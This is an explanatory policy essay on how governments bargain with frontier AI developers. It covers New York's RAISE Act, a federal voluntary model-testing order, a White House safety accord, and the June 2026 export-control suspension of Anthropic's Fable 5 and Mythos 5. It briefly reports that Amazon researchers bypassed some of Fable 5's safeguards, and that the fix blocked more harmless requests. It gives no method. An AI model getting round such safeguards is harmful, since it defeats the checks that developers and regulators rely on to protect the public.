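New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and bring the law close to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million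 for later ones. Most of the softening therefore happened while politicians were still writing the law, before any developer had to accept or refuse its terms.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The same thing happened to the main federal order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The original proposal was 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could make the US less competitive, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. If the review delayed a launch by the full period, a model losing value at a continuous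 rate of 100% a year would lose about 22% of its value in 90 days and 8% in 30.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the tests behind that decision are classified. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House briefing in August agreed to the framework, but that the administration had no plans to publish it. Outsiders could not see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. This secrecy makes it hard for the government to build a reputation for firmness, because a developer that was not at the briefing can't tell whether officials have kept to their terms or given a competitor milder ones.

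The government also collects evidence directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, building on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CIO Dive. These agreements could give officials information they would otherwise have to infer from a developer's refusals.

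On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they later accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

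Permission to deploy does not depend on the accord, so a company has nothing to gain by holding out. But the White House was considering making the accord binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that expects this has a reason to set its minimum standards low in January, since officials might use whatever standards it meets voluntarily as the starting point for the law.

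### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

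On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. On the day of the order, it objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same software flaws and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

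Talks in mid-June ended without any change (The Deep Dive, *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

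On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

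This has most of the elements of the Coase argument. The government could stop deployment, it set the terms, and the terms became milder, first after 14 days and then after another four. Offers two weeks apart are frequent by the theory's standards. In the example with developer values of 10 and 4, offers at that interval would leave the regulator with about 4.15 on average, compared with 7 if it could commit. At a decay rate of 100% a year, a model would lose about 5% of its value during an 18-day wait.

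However, while it waited, Anthropic trained a new safeguard against the reported technique, though this also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the safeguard, and the Commerce Department then reassessed the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. The department therefore had new evidence as well as a refusal, as the US drug regulator does when a company comes back with another trial.

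The public record is also consistent with less flattering explanations. Officials may have corrected an overreaction, since by Anthropic's account CAISI also found the old safeguards extremely strong. Or they may have given way to pressure, since more than 100 security researchers objected publicly to the ban, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The next developer would have good reason to hold out if it believed that pressure had worked, but not if it believed that the new safeguard had made the difference.

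The government changed both the kind of restriction and its severity. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first but only to approved users, while Fable 5 returned later to the general public with an extra safeguard. A single measure of strictness can't capture that difference. The restrictions look more like the packages that combine a limit on access with a duty of oversight, although there is no sign that officials designed them to make developers reveal anything.

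The final terms were not permanent, so the ratchet effect matters too. Anthropic showed that it could build an additional safeguard in less than three weeks, and officials can take this into account when they review its next model. Amazon's report was followed by the shutdown of a partner's product, so companies that find such weaknesses in future may hesitate to report them. That is presumably one reason Anthropic had to promise to share what it finds.

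### A staggered launch for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

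Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes the launch as approved by the government. A White House official disputed this and said companies needed no permission, citing the order of 2 June. The order's text is narrower. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department had used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after the order.

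OpenAI could presumably have refused a voluntary request, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models for two weeks. A regulator that deals with a stream of new models can gain a reputation for restricting them, even if it never openly threatens the next developer. OpenAI could also have concluded from the same events that restrictions tend to end within weeks. Two cases are too few to tell which lesson developers took.

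The staggered launch resembles the two-stage approval that Guerreiro and colleagues proposed. But only 20 companies used the model during the 13 days of early access, so the government probably learned more from the laboratory tests than from these early users.

### The regimes compared

| | EU AI Act and code | California and New York | Federal testing framework | White House accord | Export controls of June 2026 |
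|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes terms? | Law sets duties, developer drafts its own framework | Law sets duties, developer drafts its own framework | Administration, with developers | Administration and six companies | Commerce Department |
| Can officials stop deployment during talks? | Only in serious cases | No | Not under the framework | No | Yes |
| What follows refusal? | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, possible restriction | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | Model stays blocked |
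| Is approval permanent? | None needed | None needed | None needed | None needed | No, officials can withdraw it |
| How often do terms reopen? | Framework yearly, main model reports every six months | Framework yearly | No published schedule | First deadlines in December and January | At any time, in practice after 14 and 4 days |
| What must the developer disclose? | Risks, test results and serious incidents | Framework, model reports and incidents | Access to the model, if it takes part | Roadmap for safety controls | Security risks and malicious activity |
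| Closest model | Deployment while talks continue | Ratchet effect, without bargaining | Outside evidence and a limited trial | Ratchet effect, if the accord becomes law | Coase bargaining, with new evidence and temporary approval |

Only the export controls involved repeated offers while a model was off the market. None of these regimes offers a developer lasting approval in return for accepting conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply in its original form. China's rules are closer to a permit system. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. But an applicant that fails can change its model and try again, so a later approval doesn't necessarily mean that officials have relaxed their terms.

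### Fast oversight or fixed rules?

The dispute over Fable 5 is an argument for fast oversight. The government acted on a weakness within three days of the model's release, and no legislature could have written that weakness into a statute beforehand. Supporters of adaptive rules make the same point about the definitions in AI laws. In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by the state's governor, recommended thresholds that officials can update as the technology changes. SB 53 accordingly requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027.

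Developers have asked for more stable rules. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for every frontier developer. OpenAI wrote that the access process for GPT-5.6 should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has also proposed writing the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois bill into federal law, then barring states from making their own rules.

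In the Coase game, it would be strange for a capable developer to want this, since such a developer does much better when the regulator cannot commit. The companies may expect the fixed rules to be mild, which seems likely if Congress starts from the California and New York laws. Or they may worry more about sudden tightening than they hope for concessions. Anthropic had Fable 5 on the market for only three days before the terms changed, and a company in that position benefits if the regulator commits to fixed rules.

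Much of what Anthropic asks for concerns procedure, which a law can fix in place while leaving the technical standards open to change. Anthropic and other firms are drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak (a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards) is, and Anthropic expects to revise it as partners comment. If a law tied restrictions to such a scale, officials could still respond to a new jailbreak within days, but a developer's refusal to cooperate would not change the score.

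### Private regulators and whole companies

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose giving the fast-moving parts of regulation to private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes and license private bodies to achieve them, and every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of those bodies. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to hire technical experts and improve their methods faster than a government agency could.

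Competition between regulators could also remove the delay that gives a regulator its leverage. A developer that dislikes one regulator's conditions can approach another the same day, so the review interval is effectively close to zero. Conditions would then tend to fall to the mildest that the government tolerates. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check the private regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that fail. This could work only if the government were willing to close down a lenient regulator that large companies depended on. Requiring developers to disclose earlier refusals and test results when they switch regulators would also help. The auditors due under the White House accord have a weaker position than the private regulators because companies hire them voluntarily.

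Another proposal would regulate the developer instead of each model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to companies with certain features, such as very high spending on AI research and development. They consider the computing power used to train a model an unreliable guide to its risks, some of which arise inside the company before any release. California and New York already take this approach in part by placing their main duties on large developers.

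This approach suits continuing duties such as security, incident reporting and oversight of internal use, because the regulator need not renegotiate them for every model. It suits approval less well, because a developer has more reason to hold out over a licence that covers all its future models. The threat to refuse the licence is also harder to believe. In June, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models and left the rest on sale. Shutting down the whole company would have cut off far more customers, including many with no connection to the weakness that Amazon found.
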